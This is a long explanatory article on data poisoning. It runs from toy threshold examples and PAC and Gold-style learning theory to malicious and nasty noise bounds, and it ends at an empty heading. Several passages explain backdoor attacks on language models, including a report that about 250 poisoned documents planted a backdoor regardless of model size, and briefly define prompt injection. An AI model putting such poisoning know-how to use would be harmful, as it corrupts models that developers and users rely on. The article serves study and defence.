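# Data poisoning: how an adversary who supplies training data can keep a learner from the intended concept

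## What a hostile supplier of training data controls

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone who supplies part of a machine-learning model's training data chooses or alters that part so that the model learns a different rule or behaviour from the one its developers wanted. The attacker does not need to break into the developers' computers or touch the finished model. For example, a spammer can poison a filter that keeps adjusting to incoming mail just by sending it mail. Language models are more exposed because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an adversary can easily change that text.

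### Learning from examples

The standard mathematical account of learning from examples goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives its modern form. The domain is the set of all possible inputs, and the target concept is the rule that gives each input its correct label, positive or negative. The learner knows a class of candidate rules that includes the target, but not which rule is the target. A source builds the training set by drawing inputs at random from a fixed probability distribution and labelling them correctly. The learner uses this set to produce a hypothesis, its best guess at the target. The hypothesis's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input drawn from the same distribution.

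Valiant required that, for any small ε and δ, the learner reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The ε allows for rare inputs that may never turn up in training, and the δ allows for an unlucky draw, which can give a misleading sample. This is why the framework is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning.

The VC dimension measures how rich a class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a line, with everything to the right of the cut-off positive, have VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either label but no cut-off makes the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Flat boundaries in a space of d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1.

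All of this rests on two assumptions about whoever supplies the examples: that the labels are correct, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet later. A poisoner breaks at least one of them. (For a language model the target concept is a way of behaving rather than a yes-or-no rule, so the mathematics carries over only loosely. The two assumptions matter just as much.)

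### A teacher, a random source and an adversary

Suppose the target concept is "positive from 50 upwards" on a line from 0 to 100. New inputs are equally likely to be anywhere on the line, so a learner that chooses a cut-off of 53 has an error of 3%.

A teacher who knows the target can convey the cut-off with two examples, a negative one at 49.9 and a positive one at 50.1. Any cut-off that fits both lies within 0.1 of the truth. If n examples are instead sampled at random, the average gap between neighbours is about 100/n, and the learner cannot tell where in the gap the cut-off belongs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the same problem to contrast teaching with random sampling. For an error of 0.1%, a random source needs about a thousand examples, while the teacher needs only two for any level of precision.

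An adversary picks examples as deliberately as the teacher does, but aims to teach the learner a wrong rule. Zhu and colleagues treat poisoning as a special case of teaching in which the attacker also wants the changes to the training data to be small enough to escape notice.

Real attackers rarely write the whole training set, so suppose it already contains 20 honest, correctly labelled examples, spaced 5 apart from 2.5 to 97.5. The learner picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If a range of cut-offs does equally well, it takes the middle of the range. On the honest data, any cut-off between 47.5 and 52.5 makes no mistakes, so the learner picks 50 and has no error.

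Now the adversary adds three examples at 61, 61.5 and 62 and wrongly labels them negative. The old cut-off of 50 makes three mistakes. A cut-off just above 62 makes only two, on the honest positives at 52.5 and 57.5. The learner therefore moves the cut-off to 62.25, midway between 62 and the next honest example at 62.5, and its error rises from 0 to 12.25%. The three false examples make up 13% of the enlarged training set. They could not have pushed the cut-off past 62.5, because it would then misclassify a third honest example and make as many mistakes as the old cut-off. Each further false example lets the adversary move the cut-off roughly 5 further.

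### What the attacker wants

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, who compute the worst possible attack on very small models, put all of it into one optimisation problem. In condensed form it reads:

$$\max_{\tilde D \,\in\, T(D)} J\big(M(\tilde D)\big)$$

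Here D is the clean training set and T(D) is the collection of altered training sets the attacker can produce. M is the training procedure, which turns a training set into a model, and J measures how well that model serves the attacker. The attacker's goal determines J, the attacker's options determine T, and knowledge of D and M determines how well the attacker can solve the problem. The problem is hard even with full knowledge. Zhu and colleagues note that simple versions of the equivalent teaching problem are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves them efficiently in every case.

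In an availability attack, J is the model's error on ordinary inputs, and the cut-off at 62.25 is a small success of this kind. Such attacks tend to be easy to notice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the damage usually shows up in the accuracy figures developers already track.

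A targeted attack aims at particular inputs chosen in advance. An attacker who wants an item at 60 on the line classed as negative can achieve this with the same three false examples, but they also cause many other errors that somebody may notice. With a richer class of rules, the attacker can bend the boundary around one input and leave the rest of it nearly unchanged.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. A cut-off on a line cannot encode one. But if every input has a second feature, a mark that ordinary inputs almost never carry, and the rules can treat marked inputs separately, then a few marked examples with the attacker's label can teach an exception that no test on ordinary inputs will reveal. To use the backdoor, the attacker must later put the mark on an input, and Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoors as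 the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data. The attacker wants the model to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present and keep its accuracy when it is absent, as in the threat model of *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned images.

Terminology varies between papers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls availability attacks "indiscriminate". *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classifies backdoors as "integrity attacks", in contrast to attacks on availability.

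### What the attacker knows

Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the clean training data, the model and its training method, and the test inputs that the attacker wants misclassified. A white-box attacker knows all three. Few real attackers do, but the assumption is useful to defenders because a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed one with the same options. A black-box attacker typically gathers similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, designs the poison against the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the target model.

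The effect of false examples depends on the training method, even for points on a line. A second learner averages the negative examples, averages the positive ones and puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages. On the honest data, its cut-off is also 50. The three false negatives at 61, 61.5 and 62 move it only to 54.2. Three false negatives at 100 would move it to 58.7, but they would not move the first learner's cut-off, because accommodating them would mean getting all ten honest positives wrong.

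Teachers have the same problem when they misjudge the learner. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a teacher wants to convey a slope of 1 to a learner whose method shrinks every estimate towards zero, so the teacher provides data with a steeper slope to compensate. If the learner shrinks twice as strongly as the teacher assumed, it learns a slope of 2/3.

Knowing the test input gives the adversary a separate and considerable advantage. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary who sees the test input before choosing the poison, while the learner never finds out which input is the target. The paper counts an input as lost if some permitted change to the training set would make the learner get it wrong. With three added examples, the adversary on the line can push the first learner's cut-off up to nearly 62.5 or, with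 the mirror-image attack, down to nearly 37.5. No single attack produces an error above 12.5%, but because the adversary can choose the attack to suit the test input, every input between those two limits, a quarter of the line, is at risk.

### What the attacker can change

An attacker may be able to add examples, relabel existing ones, replace them, or add only examples with correct labels. These powers differ greatly in strength. The table shows what an attacker who knows all the honest data can do to the first learner with three examples.

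| Option | What the attacker does | Learned cut-off | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, correct labels only | Adds true negatives at 49.7, 49.8 and 49.9 | 51.2 | 1.2% |
| Add, any labels | Adds false negatives at 61, 61.5 and 62 | 62.25 | 12.25% |
| Relabel | Turns the positives at 62.5, 67.5 and 72.5 into negatives | 75 | 25% |
| Replace | Deletes the positives at 52.5, 57.5 and 62.5, adds false negatives at 76, 76.5 and 77 | 77.25 | 27.25% |

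Relabelling an example does twice the damage of adding one because it both creates a falsely labelled negative example and removes a correctly labelled positive one that was evidence against the shift the attacker wants. Replacing an example has the same double effect and also lets the attacker choose where the false example lies.

Correct labels limit the attacker here, because the true cut-off makes no mistakes on them and the learner can drift only within the gap around 50. The averaging learner is more exposed, because an attacker can mislead it just by choosing which correctly labelled examples to supply. Adding genuine positives at 100 raises its cut-off to 52.9 with three of them, and towards 62.5 as their number grows.

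In a clean-label attack, every example the attacker adds has a correct or plausible label. Real attackers often face this restriction because they don't control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus software assigns the label. They also report that clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

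Sosnin and colleagues describe these options with two limits, one on how far the attacker may shift an input and one on how far they may change its label. If the first limit is zero, the attacker can only relabel examples, and if the second is zero, the attack is clean-label. They treat arbitrary replacement as a separate and stronger power. Learning theorists model replacement mainly as malicious noise, in which the adversary may replace only examples selected at random, or as nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the whole clean sample and chooses which examples to replace.

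### Budgets as shares and as counts

Every threat model also needs a limit on how much data the adversary can poison, called the poison budget. The budget is either a share of the training set, usually written η, or a number of examples. For a training set of fixed size n, the two are interchangeable, since a share η is ηn examples. If the training set grows, a fixed share allows more poisoned examples than before, but a fixed number does not.

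For the first learner on the line, how far the cut-off moves depends on the share of examples that are false. With 2,000 evenly spaced honest examples instead of 20, three false ones move the cut-off by only about 0.12. The adversary would need about 245 to bring it back to 62.25. If every learner behaved like this, collecting more honest data would be a defence in itself.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1%. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and learned from about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a share of 0.1% would have meant some 155,000 documents of the length they used. They fixed the number of documents instead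 and found that 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tried. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attacker did the same work in both cases, but comparing only the shares would make the larger model seem some twenty times easier to poison.

Counts are also convenient for stating guarantees. A certified defence is a training method with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction or push the error above a bound. In the form Hanneke and colleagues describe, the learner returns a number k with each prediction, and replacing any k training examples leaves that prediction unchanged. The number can be zero, in which case the certificate guarantees nothing.

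### Attacks that come after training

Poisoning changes what a model learns, whereas several better-known attacks leave the trained model as it is and work on its input. The oldest of these is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input until a fixed model gets it wrong. Suppose a filter gives each message a spam score and blocks those that score 50 or more. A spammer whose message scores 51 can reword it until it scores 49, but the cut-off stays at 50, so the next spammer has to do the same work. If a spammer instead poisons the training data so that the cut-off rises to 62.25, the original message gets through unchanged, and so does anyone else's message that scores below 62.25.

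Prompt injection is the counterpart for language models. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text that arrives as data can act as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in a document or web page that the system will fetch while running. Neither attack alters the model's parameters.

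A backdoor attack involves both training and use, since the trigger appears during use but works only because the model learned to respond to it in training. A doctored web page is poison if a developer collects it for the training set. If a finished system instead looks up the page to answer a question, the page is an indirect prompt injection, and inspecting the training data would not have found it.

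## Identifying a language from a stream an adversary controls, 1967 to 2026

The mathematical study of hostile suppliers of data is older than any of these attacks. In 1967 Mark Gold published a model of what a learner can infer about a language from examples alone when an adversary chooses their order. A language in this model is any set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. Because all possible strings can be numbered, sets of whole numbers can illustrate the model just as well.

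### Gold's game

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe the game in *Language Generation in the Limit*. The learner knows a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and presents its strings one at a time. It may use any order and repeat strings, but it must eventually present every string in the target and may never present any other. After each string, the learner guesses a language from the list and gets no feedback on whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some step on, every guess is correct.

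Gold's adversary gives the learner only correct data. In modern terms, this is a clean-label attacker who supplies the entire training set, but who chooses the target first and then controls only the order of the examples.

Suppose a learner has two candidate languages, where A is the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on, and B is the even numbers plus the number 1. A learner that guesses A until it sees a 1, and B from then on, will always end up right. But if the target is B, the adversary can withhold the 1 for any finite number of steps, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess, even with only two candidates.

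When the list of candidate languages is infinite, an adversary can defeat every learner just by choosing the order of the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this with arithmetic progressions, and the argument needs only part of their list: "all integers", "all integers from 0 upwards", "all integers from −1 upwards", and so on down. The adversary starts by presenting 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps counting. The learner must eventually guess "from 0 upwards", because that is the target if the counting never stops. When it does, the adversary presents −1 and then carries on counting upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards". The adversary then repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary keeps counting and the learner fails on that target. Otherwise, the stream eventually includes every integer, so the target is "all integers"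 and the learner has guessed a wrong language infinitely many times.

This argument holds however much computing power the learner has. Gold showed that identification fails even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of candidate languages allow identification. A learner can fail by guessing too broadly. It sees only valid strings, so if it guesses a language that contains the whole target and more, no later string will contradict the guess.

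Angluin's condition is that each language on the list has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that is not contained in any language on the list that is a proper subset of it. The learner can guess the first language on the list that contains every string seen so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. It never guesses a language that properly contains the target, because that language's tell-tale includes at least one string outside the target. It rules out a language that lacks some string of the target when that string arrives, so its guesses settle on the target.

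Every finite list of languages meets the condition. In the pair above, the tell-tale of B is the number 1. The list of integer languages fails because "all integers" has no tell-tale. Any finite set of integers fits inside one of the languages that start at some negative number.

### One false string

Later work let the adversary present false examples. In the most common version, studied since 1985 under the name "noisy texts", the adversary still presents every string of the target language but also inserts a finite number of strings from outside it, as Raman and Raman (2025) explain in *Generation from Noisy Examples*.

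One false example is enough to make A and B indistinguishable to the learner. If the target is B, a stream with no false examples might run 1, 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. If the target is A, the adversary can produce the same stream by putting a false 1 at the front. However much data the learner receives, it makes the same guesses in both cases, and those guesses cannot be right for both targets.

When a learner chose a cut-off on a line by counting mistakes, three false examples lost most of their effect as the honest data grew. Here the false share also shrinks towards zero, but the attack remains just as effective because the learner's answer depends on one string, which the adversary has forged. An adversary who can withhold strings gets the same result by leaving the 1 out of a stream for B.

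It might seem that this hardly matters, given that A and B differ by a single number. But a learner that doesn't know how many strings are false can also fail on candidates that differ a great deal. Suppose the candidates are the even numbers and all whole numbers. The adversary presents even numbers until the learner guesses "even numbers", slips in an odd number, goes back to even numbers until the learner repeats the guess, and so on. The learner has to keep coming back to that guess, because every odd number so far might be false. In the end all the odd numbers have appeared, so the stream was an honest one for "all whole numbers", and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. If the learner knew that at most ten strings were false, it could wait for the eleventh odd number and then switch for good. (For A and B, even knowing that there is at most one false string would be no use.)

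### Producing strings instead of naming the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the learner an easier job. At each step it must name an unseen string rather than a language. The learner "generates in the limit" if, from some step on, every string it names belongs to the target language.

With A and B, the learner can name even numbers it hasn't seen. They belong to both languages, so it doesn't matter whether the 1 was genuine. With the list of integers, it can name the number after the largest one seen so far, which belongs to every candidate that fits the stream. In both cases the learner succeeds without ever finding out which language is the target.

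Their main theorem is that one learner can do this for every countable collection, meaning every collection that one can arrange in a list, however long. Naming strings that all the remaining candidates share is not enough in general, because there may be no unseen ones. The learner instead proceeds as follows at step *t*:

1. It takes the first *t* languages on the list and discards any that lack a string seen so far.
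2. From the rest it keeps only the "critical" languages, those that lie inside every surviving language earlier on the list. These form a chain, each inside the one before.
3. It names an unseen string from the last language in the chain.

Only finitely many languages come before the target on the list. Those that lack at least one of the target's strings eventually drop out, and the rest contain the target. From then on, the target is in the chain and contains every later language in the chain, so the strings the learner names are valid.

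If the list is finite, the number of distinct examples the learner needs depends only on the list. No such bound exists for identification, as A and B show.

The learner gives up breadth, because the languages at the end of the chain can be smaller and smaller parts of the target. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that a learner producing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English.

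### How much contamination generation survives

Raman and Raman showed that a learner can still generate from every countable collection when the stream contains finitely many false strings, even if it does not know how many there are or where they are. One way to see why is to consider only the second half of the strings received so far. Once the stream is more than twice as long as it was when the last false string arrived, that half contains no false strings.

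This stops working if the false strings never end. Mehrotra and colleagues found how much of this the learner can stand. Write $x_t$ for the string at step *t* and *K* for the target. Generation remains possible for every countable collection if the false share of the stream tends to zero,

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{t \le n : x_t \notin K\}\big| \to 0,$$

even if the adversary also withholds infinitely many of the target's strings.

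Because any string may be false, the learner ranks the languages instead of discarding those that lack a string. The first language on the list may lack up to 1/4 of the strings received so far, the second 1/8, the third 1/16, and so on. A language's rank is its position on the list plus the step since which it has stayed within this tolerance, and lower ranks come first. The target exceeds its tolerance only finitely often, so its rank eventually stops changing. The learner works down the ranking, keeping only the strings shared by every language so far, and stops before that shared set becomes finite. Because the tolerances add up to 1/2, at least half of the strings received so far belong to all of the languages ranked down to the target. Their shared set is therefore infinite, so the learner gets at least as far as the target and the strings it names are valid.

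Any constant share of false strings, however small, can defeat the learner on some collections of languages. One such collection has 100 languages, the first consisting of all positive whole numbers except those whose last two digits are 00, the second of all except those ending in 01, and so on up to 99. An adversary who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on produces a stream that fits all 100 languages, with about 1% of it false for each. No number belongs to all 100, so any number the learner names is wrong for at least one of them. The learner can still succeed on other collections. For A and B, it could name even numbers without looking at the stream. Whether the learner can succeed depends on whether the languages that fit the contaminated stream have infinitely many strings in common.

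Requiring breadth makes the learner more vulnerable to contamination. In 2025, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed measuring breadth by density, roughly the fraction of the target that the learner's outputs cover over the whole game. They showed that for every countable collection, a learner given an uncontaminated stream can cover at least an eighth of the target. Mehrotra and colleagues found that this guarantee still holds when the stream contains finitely many false strings. Contamination can lower the guarantee under a stricter measure, based on everything the learner could produce at a given moment. If the candidates are the even numbers and all whole numbers, finite contamination limits the guaranteed density to 1/2. With the prime numbers in place of the even numbers, the limit is zero.

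If the stream contains infinitely many false strings, however rare they are, then for some collections no learner can guarantee either kind of density. Suppose one candidate language is the positive even numbers and the other is the odd numbers together with 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The adversary presents mostly these powers of ten, which belong to both languages. At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it presents the next positive whole number that is not one of these powers. The stream then contains every string of both languages, and whichever is the target, at most 20 of the first million strings are false. A learner that succeeds on both targets must eventually name only powers of ten, which make up a vanishing fraction of either language.

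This attack relies on presenting very large numbers early, so Mehrotra and colleagues also study an adversary with less freedom over the order. They arrange the target's strings from easy to hard and require that, from some point on, any true string at step *n* come from the first *Mn* in that arrangement, where *M* is a constant. The powers of ten break this rule for any *M*. If the adversary follows the rule and the share of false strings tends to zero, a learner can cover nearly 1/(2*M*) of the target for every countable collection. They suggest that curriculum learning, the practice of training on easier material first, may be crucial for learning from contaminated web data, but the theorem does not test this hypothesis about real training.

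The effect of additional false strings depends on what may determine the point from which the learner must be right. In generation in the limit, that point can depend on both the target and the order of the stream. In non-uniform generation it can depend only on the target, and in uniform generation it must be the same for the whole collection. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that in both the uniform and non-uniform settings, a single false string makes generation impossible for some collections, but any further finite number does no additional harm. For generation in the limit, Li and Zhang cite a result by Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026) that for every number *i*, some collection tolerates *i* false strings but not *i* + 1.

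Most of these losses concern uncountable collections, which are too large to arrange in a list. Any collection whose languages all have finite descriptions, such as grammars or computer programs, is countable, so Raman and Raman's theorem covers it. The exception is uniform generation, since they found a countable collection for which a single false string makes it impossible.

### What the model leaves out

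Success in the limit sets no bound on how long the learner takes to succeed. A stream can meet the vanishing-share condition even if most of its first trillion strings are false, and a learner can output a trillion invalid strings before it outputs only valid ones. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. A learner that generates in the limit would eventually recover from this finite contamination, but a developer who trains on a finite dataset and then releases the model has no such guarantee.

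The model also does not account for how much computation the learner needs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner only has to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list, but it may make any number of these checks. Mehrotra and colleagues' learner for finite contamination uses the same checks. Their learner for infinite contamination also needs a way to determine whether several languages share infinitely many strings, and for rich enough classes of languages no program can always do that.

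Finally, Gold's model has no probabilities. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, note that, without privacy constraints, learners can identify exactly the same collections from random draws as from an adversary's stream. But probabilities make it possible to measure how much a mistake matters. Gold's learner fails if it confuses A with B, even if the number 1 almost never comes up in use. In the probabilistic models of corrupted examples, which date from 1985, that would be a very small error.

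## The share of corrupted examples that learning can survive, 1985 to 2026

In 1985, Valiant added a hostile supplier of examples to the PAC framework, creating the first probabilistic model of such an adversary. A PAC learner only has to get its error below a chosen ε, so researchers could use the model to calculate what share of false examples makes a given accuracy impossible.

### Malicious noise

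In Valiant's model, which learning theorists call malicious noise, each training example has an independent probability η of coming from the adversary, who can choose any input and label. Otherwise, the learner receives a random input with its correct label. The adversary's examples are not marked, and the learner's error is measured only on clean inputs.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li describe an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the target concept, the distribution of inputs and the learner's current internal state. They wanted to cover accidents as well as sabotage. A transmission line may rarely fail, but when it does it can corrupt data in ways that no simple statistical model describes, so they assumed nothing about the errors except how often they occur.

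The coin restricts the adversary, who cannot choose which honest examples to suppress. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses this restriction to distinguish noise from poisoning. Under noise, chance selects the examples that the adversary may corrupt, while a poisoner has a budget and picks the targets. Malicious noise still describes one common kind of poisoner quite well. Someone who adds k examples to n honest ones controls a share η = k/(n + k) of the combined data, and the honest examples remain a random sample.

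### Two concepts that produce the same data

Valiant suspected that learning could survive only very low rates of malicious noise. Kearns and Li proved it in a paper of 1988, which they published in full in 1993. Their proof uses four inputs and separate sources of positive and negative examples, a common set-up at the time. Diochnos gives a simpler version with two inputs and one source:

1. Take two concepts that agree on an input u and disagree on an input v. Both label u positive, but only the first labels v positive.
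2. Let v turn up with probability ε and u the rest of the time. A hypothesis that gets v wrong then has an error of at least ε, which is too much.
3. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it supplies v with the wrong label.
4. The learner therefore sees v with the right label with probability (1 − η)ε, and v with the wrong label with probability η.
5. These two probabilities are equal when

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

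At that noise rate the learner sees v equally often with each label, whichever concept is the target.

Suppose the learner must get its error below 10%. Among 1,000 clean examples, about 900 are at u and 100 at v. The adversary adds 100 more at v, all mislabeled. Of the learner's 1,100 examples, 900 are now at u, 100 are at v with a positive label, and 100 are at v with a negative label. The learner would have the same data if the other concept were the target. The adversary's share is 100 out of 1,100, or 9.1%, which is 0.1/1.1.

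Collecting more data doesn't help, since a million clean examples and 100,000 false ones have the same proportions as 1,000 and 100. An adversary that controls a larger share than it needs can make its remaining examples honest. With only 60 false examples per 1,000 clean ones, the correct label would win at v by 100 to 60, but the adversary could still make two concepts indistinguishable if they disagreed only on an input of probability 6%.

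The adversary in this proof uses very little of the power that the model grants. It has to know the target concept and one suitable input, but it needs no computing power and no knowledge of the learner, so the limit also applies to much weaker attackers. The adversary's other powers matter when proving that learning succeeds, because such a proof must hold against all of them.

### Why choosing the input matters

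Random label errors do far less harm. In a model that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, the inputs are genuine and each label flips independently with probability η. If η is 0.3, about 70 of the 100 labels at v would still be right, so a majority vote would recover the correct one.

The same thing happens for any class of rules. A rule with true error R disagrees with a randomly mislabelled example in two cases: the label is right and the rule is wrong, or the label is wrong and the rule is right. As Diochnos shows, the total probability of a disagreement is

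$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

For any noise rate η below 1/2, a rule's expected number of disagreements with the noisy data increases with its true error R, so the rule with the lowest true error also has the fewest expected disagreements. The noise only shrinks the differences between rules, which makes them harder to detect. In Diochnos's bound, the number of examples the learner needs grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is about 6 times the noise-free number at a noise rate of 30% and 100 times at 45%.

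The learner can still tolerate any rate below 1/2 if an adversary decides whether to flip each label that the coin selects. Chance still determines which labels the adversary can flip, so it can corrupt only about a share η of the labels at v. Under malicious noise, the adversary can place all of its corrupted examples at v.

### Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes

A learner can come close to the limit of Kearns and Li by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, as the first learner on the line did. The target concept makes mistakes only on the adversary's examples, a share η of the whole, so the chosen rule gets at most that share wrong. Let e be the chosen rule's error on clean inputs. In a large sample, its mistakes on honest examples alone make up about e(1 − η) of the training set. Hence e(1 − η) ≤ η, or

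$$e \le \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

This bound is the two-concept limit solved for the error instead of the noise rate. On the line, three false examples among 23 give a bound of 3/20, or 15%. The attack produced an error of 12.25%.

The argument requires enough honest examples to estimate the error of every rule in the class simultaneously, and the number needed grows with the VC dimension. Kearns and Li's theorem about this method covers only noise rates below ε/4. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives η/(1 − η) as the established optimal error for deterministic hypotheses, which always give the same input the same label.

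The learner needs more data as the noise rate approaches the limit of ε/(1 + ε). In *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999), Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved that it needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and Δ is the gap between the noise rate and the limit. The first term quadruples each time the gap halves.

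### What efficient algorithms can tolerate

For many classes of rules, nobody knows a fast way to find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. Kearns and Li showed that this can be hard even for conjunctions, which are rules such as "positive if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present". They related the problem to set cover, where each set has a weight and the goal is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every element of a list.

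In their translation, each set becomes a feature, and each element becomes a negative example that lacks exactly the features whose sets contain it. A conjunction therefore rejects all the negative examples only if its features' sets cover every element. A positive example that lacks only one feature appears with a frequency proportional to the cost of that feature's set, so a conjunction's error rate on the positive examples is proportional to the cost of its cover. The learner has no way to distinguish these examples from an adversary's. An efficient algorithm that outputs conjunctions and tolerates a noise rate of ε/r would also find covers costing at most 2r times the cheapest. The best method known at the time could return a cover whose cost exceeded the minimum by a factor logarithmic in the problem's size, so a learning algorithm that tolerated a noise rate much closer to the limit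 would have been a breakthrough on set cover.

Symmetric functions, which depend only on how many of an input's n features are present, are one class that avoids this difficulty. For each possible count, an algorithm can choose the label that most examples with that count have. Kearns and Li proved that this algorithm tolerates a noise rate that is a constant fraction of ε, however large n is.

That algorithm needs both positive and negative examples. With positive examples alone, no algorithm, however slow, can learn symmetric functions when the corruption rate is ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. For 101 features and a 10% error, that rate is 0.1%. The adversary exploits a set of possible target concepts, each of which rejects a different input and accepts all the others. It supplies the input that the target rejects, as a positive example, about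 as often as each of the others appears in the genuine examples. The learner has to accept some of these inputs but can't tell which one is false.

Kearns and Li also found a general way to make an efficient algorithm more robust. If the algorithm needs s examples when the data are clean, the learner runs it on enough separate batches of s examples that at least one batch is likely to contain no false ones. With batches of 100 and a noise rate of 4.6%, about one batch in 110 is clean. The learner can't tell which batch that is, so it tests all the resulting hypotheses on further examples and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. This method tolerates a noise rate on the order of (ln s)/s. Richer classes need a larger s, which lowers the tolerable rate, whereas the limit of ε/(1 + ε) doesn't depend on the richness of the class.

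The distribution of inputs can matter greatly when learning halfspaces, which are concepts defined by a flat boundary in n dimensions. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) cites a 2016 result by Amit Daniely for inputs that may follow any distribution. Under plausible assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can do appreciably better than guessing in this setting in high dimensions, even at a very small constant noise rate. The 2017 paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is proportional to the noise rate if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. The algorithm estimates how strongly the labels correlate with simple functions of the input, and repeatedly removes points that lie further out than Gaussian data should. Because the distribution of clean inputs is known,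 the adversary has fewer places to put influential false examples.

### Nasty noise

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved their result against the stronger adversary of the nasty-noise model, which *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) had introduced. This adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which share η to replace, so it can remove clean examples as well as add false ones.

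If the adversary can corrupt 10% of 1,000 examples and v has a probability of 20%, about 200 examples are at v, all with the correct label. The adversary flips the labels of 100 of them, which leaves about 100 positive and 100 negative labels at v whichever concept is the target. A deterministic hypothesis must choose one label for v, so its error is 20%, or 2η, for one of the two targets. Malicious noise at the same rate could force an error of only 11.1%.

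Choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes again achieves the optimum. The target disagrees with at most a share η of the corrupted sample, so the chosen rule does too. Restoring the original examples can add at most another η of mistakes, for a total of 2η. When the adversary on the line replaced three of 20 examples, this bound was 30%, and the attack achieved 27.25%.

These limits differ by about a factor of two, but that doesn't settle whether nasty noise is much worse for efficient algorithms. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) were the first to study that question in general, in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, first posted in November 2025. They found that the answer depends on what the learner has to handle.

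If the learner must cope with any distribution of inputs, malicious noise and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. Whenever an efficient algorithm achieves an error of ε under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient algorithm achieves about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. Substituting the optimal malicious-noise error of η/(1 − η) for ε gives exactly 2η. The equivalence also extends existing techniques for malicious noise to nasty noise, including the batch method of Kearns and Li, which nobody had previously extended this way.

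If the learner only has to handle one fixed distribution, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise it can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, say 1,000, there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof uses an artificial class built for the purpose and assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

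The separation relies on contradictions in the data. A malicious adversary cannot delete an honest example, so if it supplies the same input with the opposite label, both versions remain in the training set. At least one of them is false, and the learner can use the contradiction to work out what the adversary is doing. A nasty adversary can replace the honest example and leave no contradiction.

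Many algorithms do not use such clues. Blanc and colleagues consider algorithms whose output stays the same when someone adds one input twice with opposite labels. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it also tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The rate is halved because a malicious adversary needs two examples to imitate one replacement, one to cancel the honest example and another to supply the false one. The same cryptographic assumption implies that no better factor is possible in general.

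### Hypotheses that toss a coin

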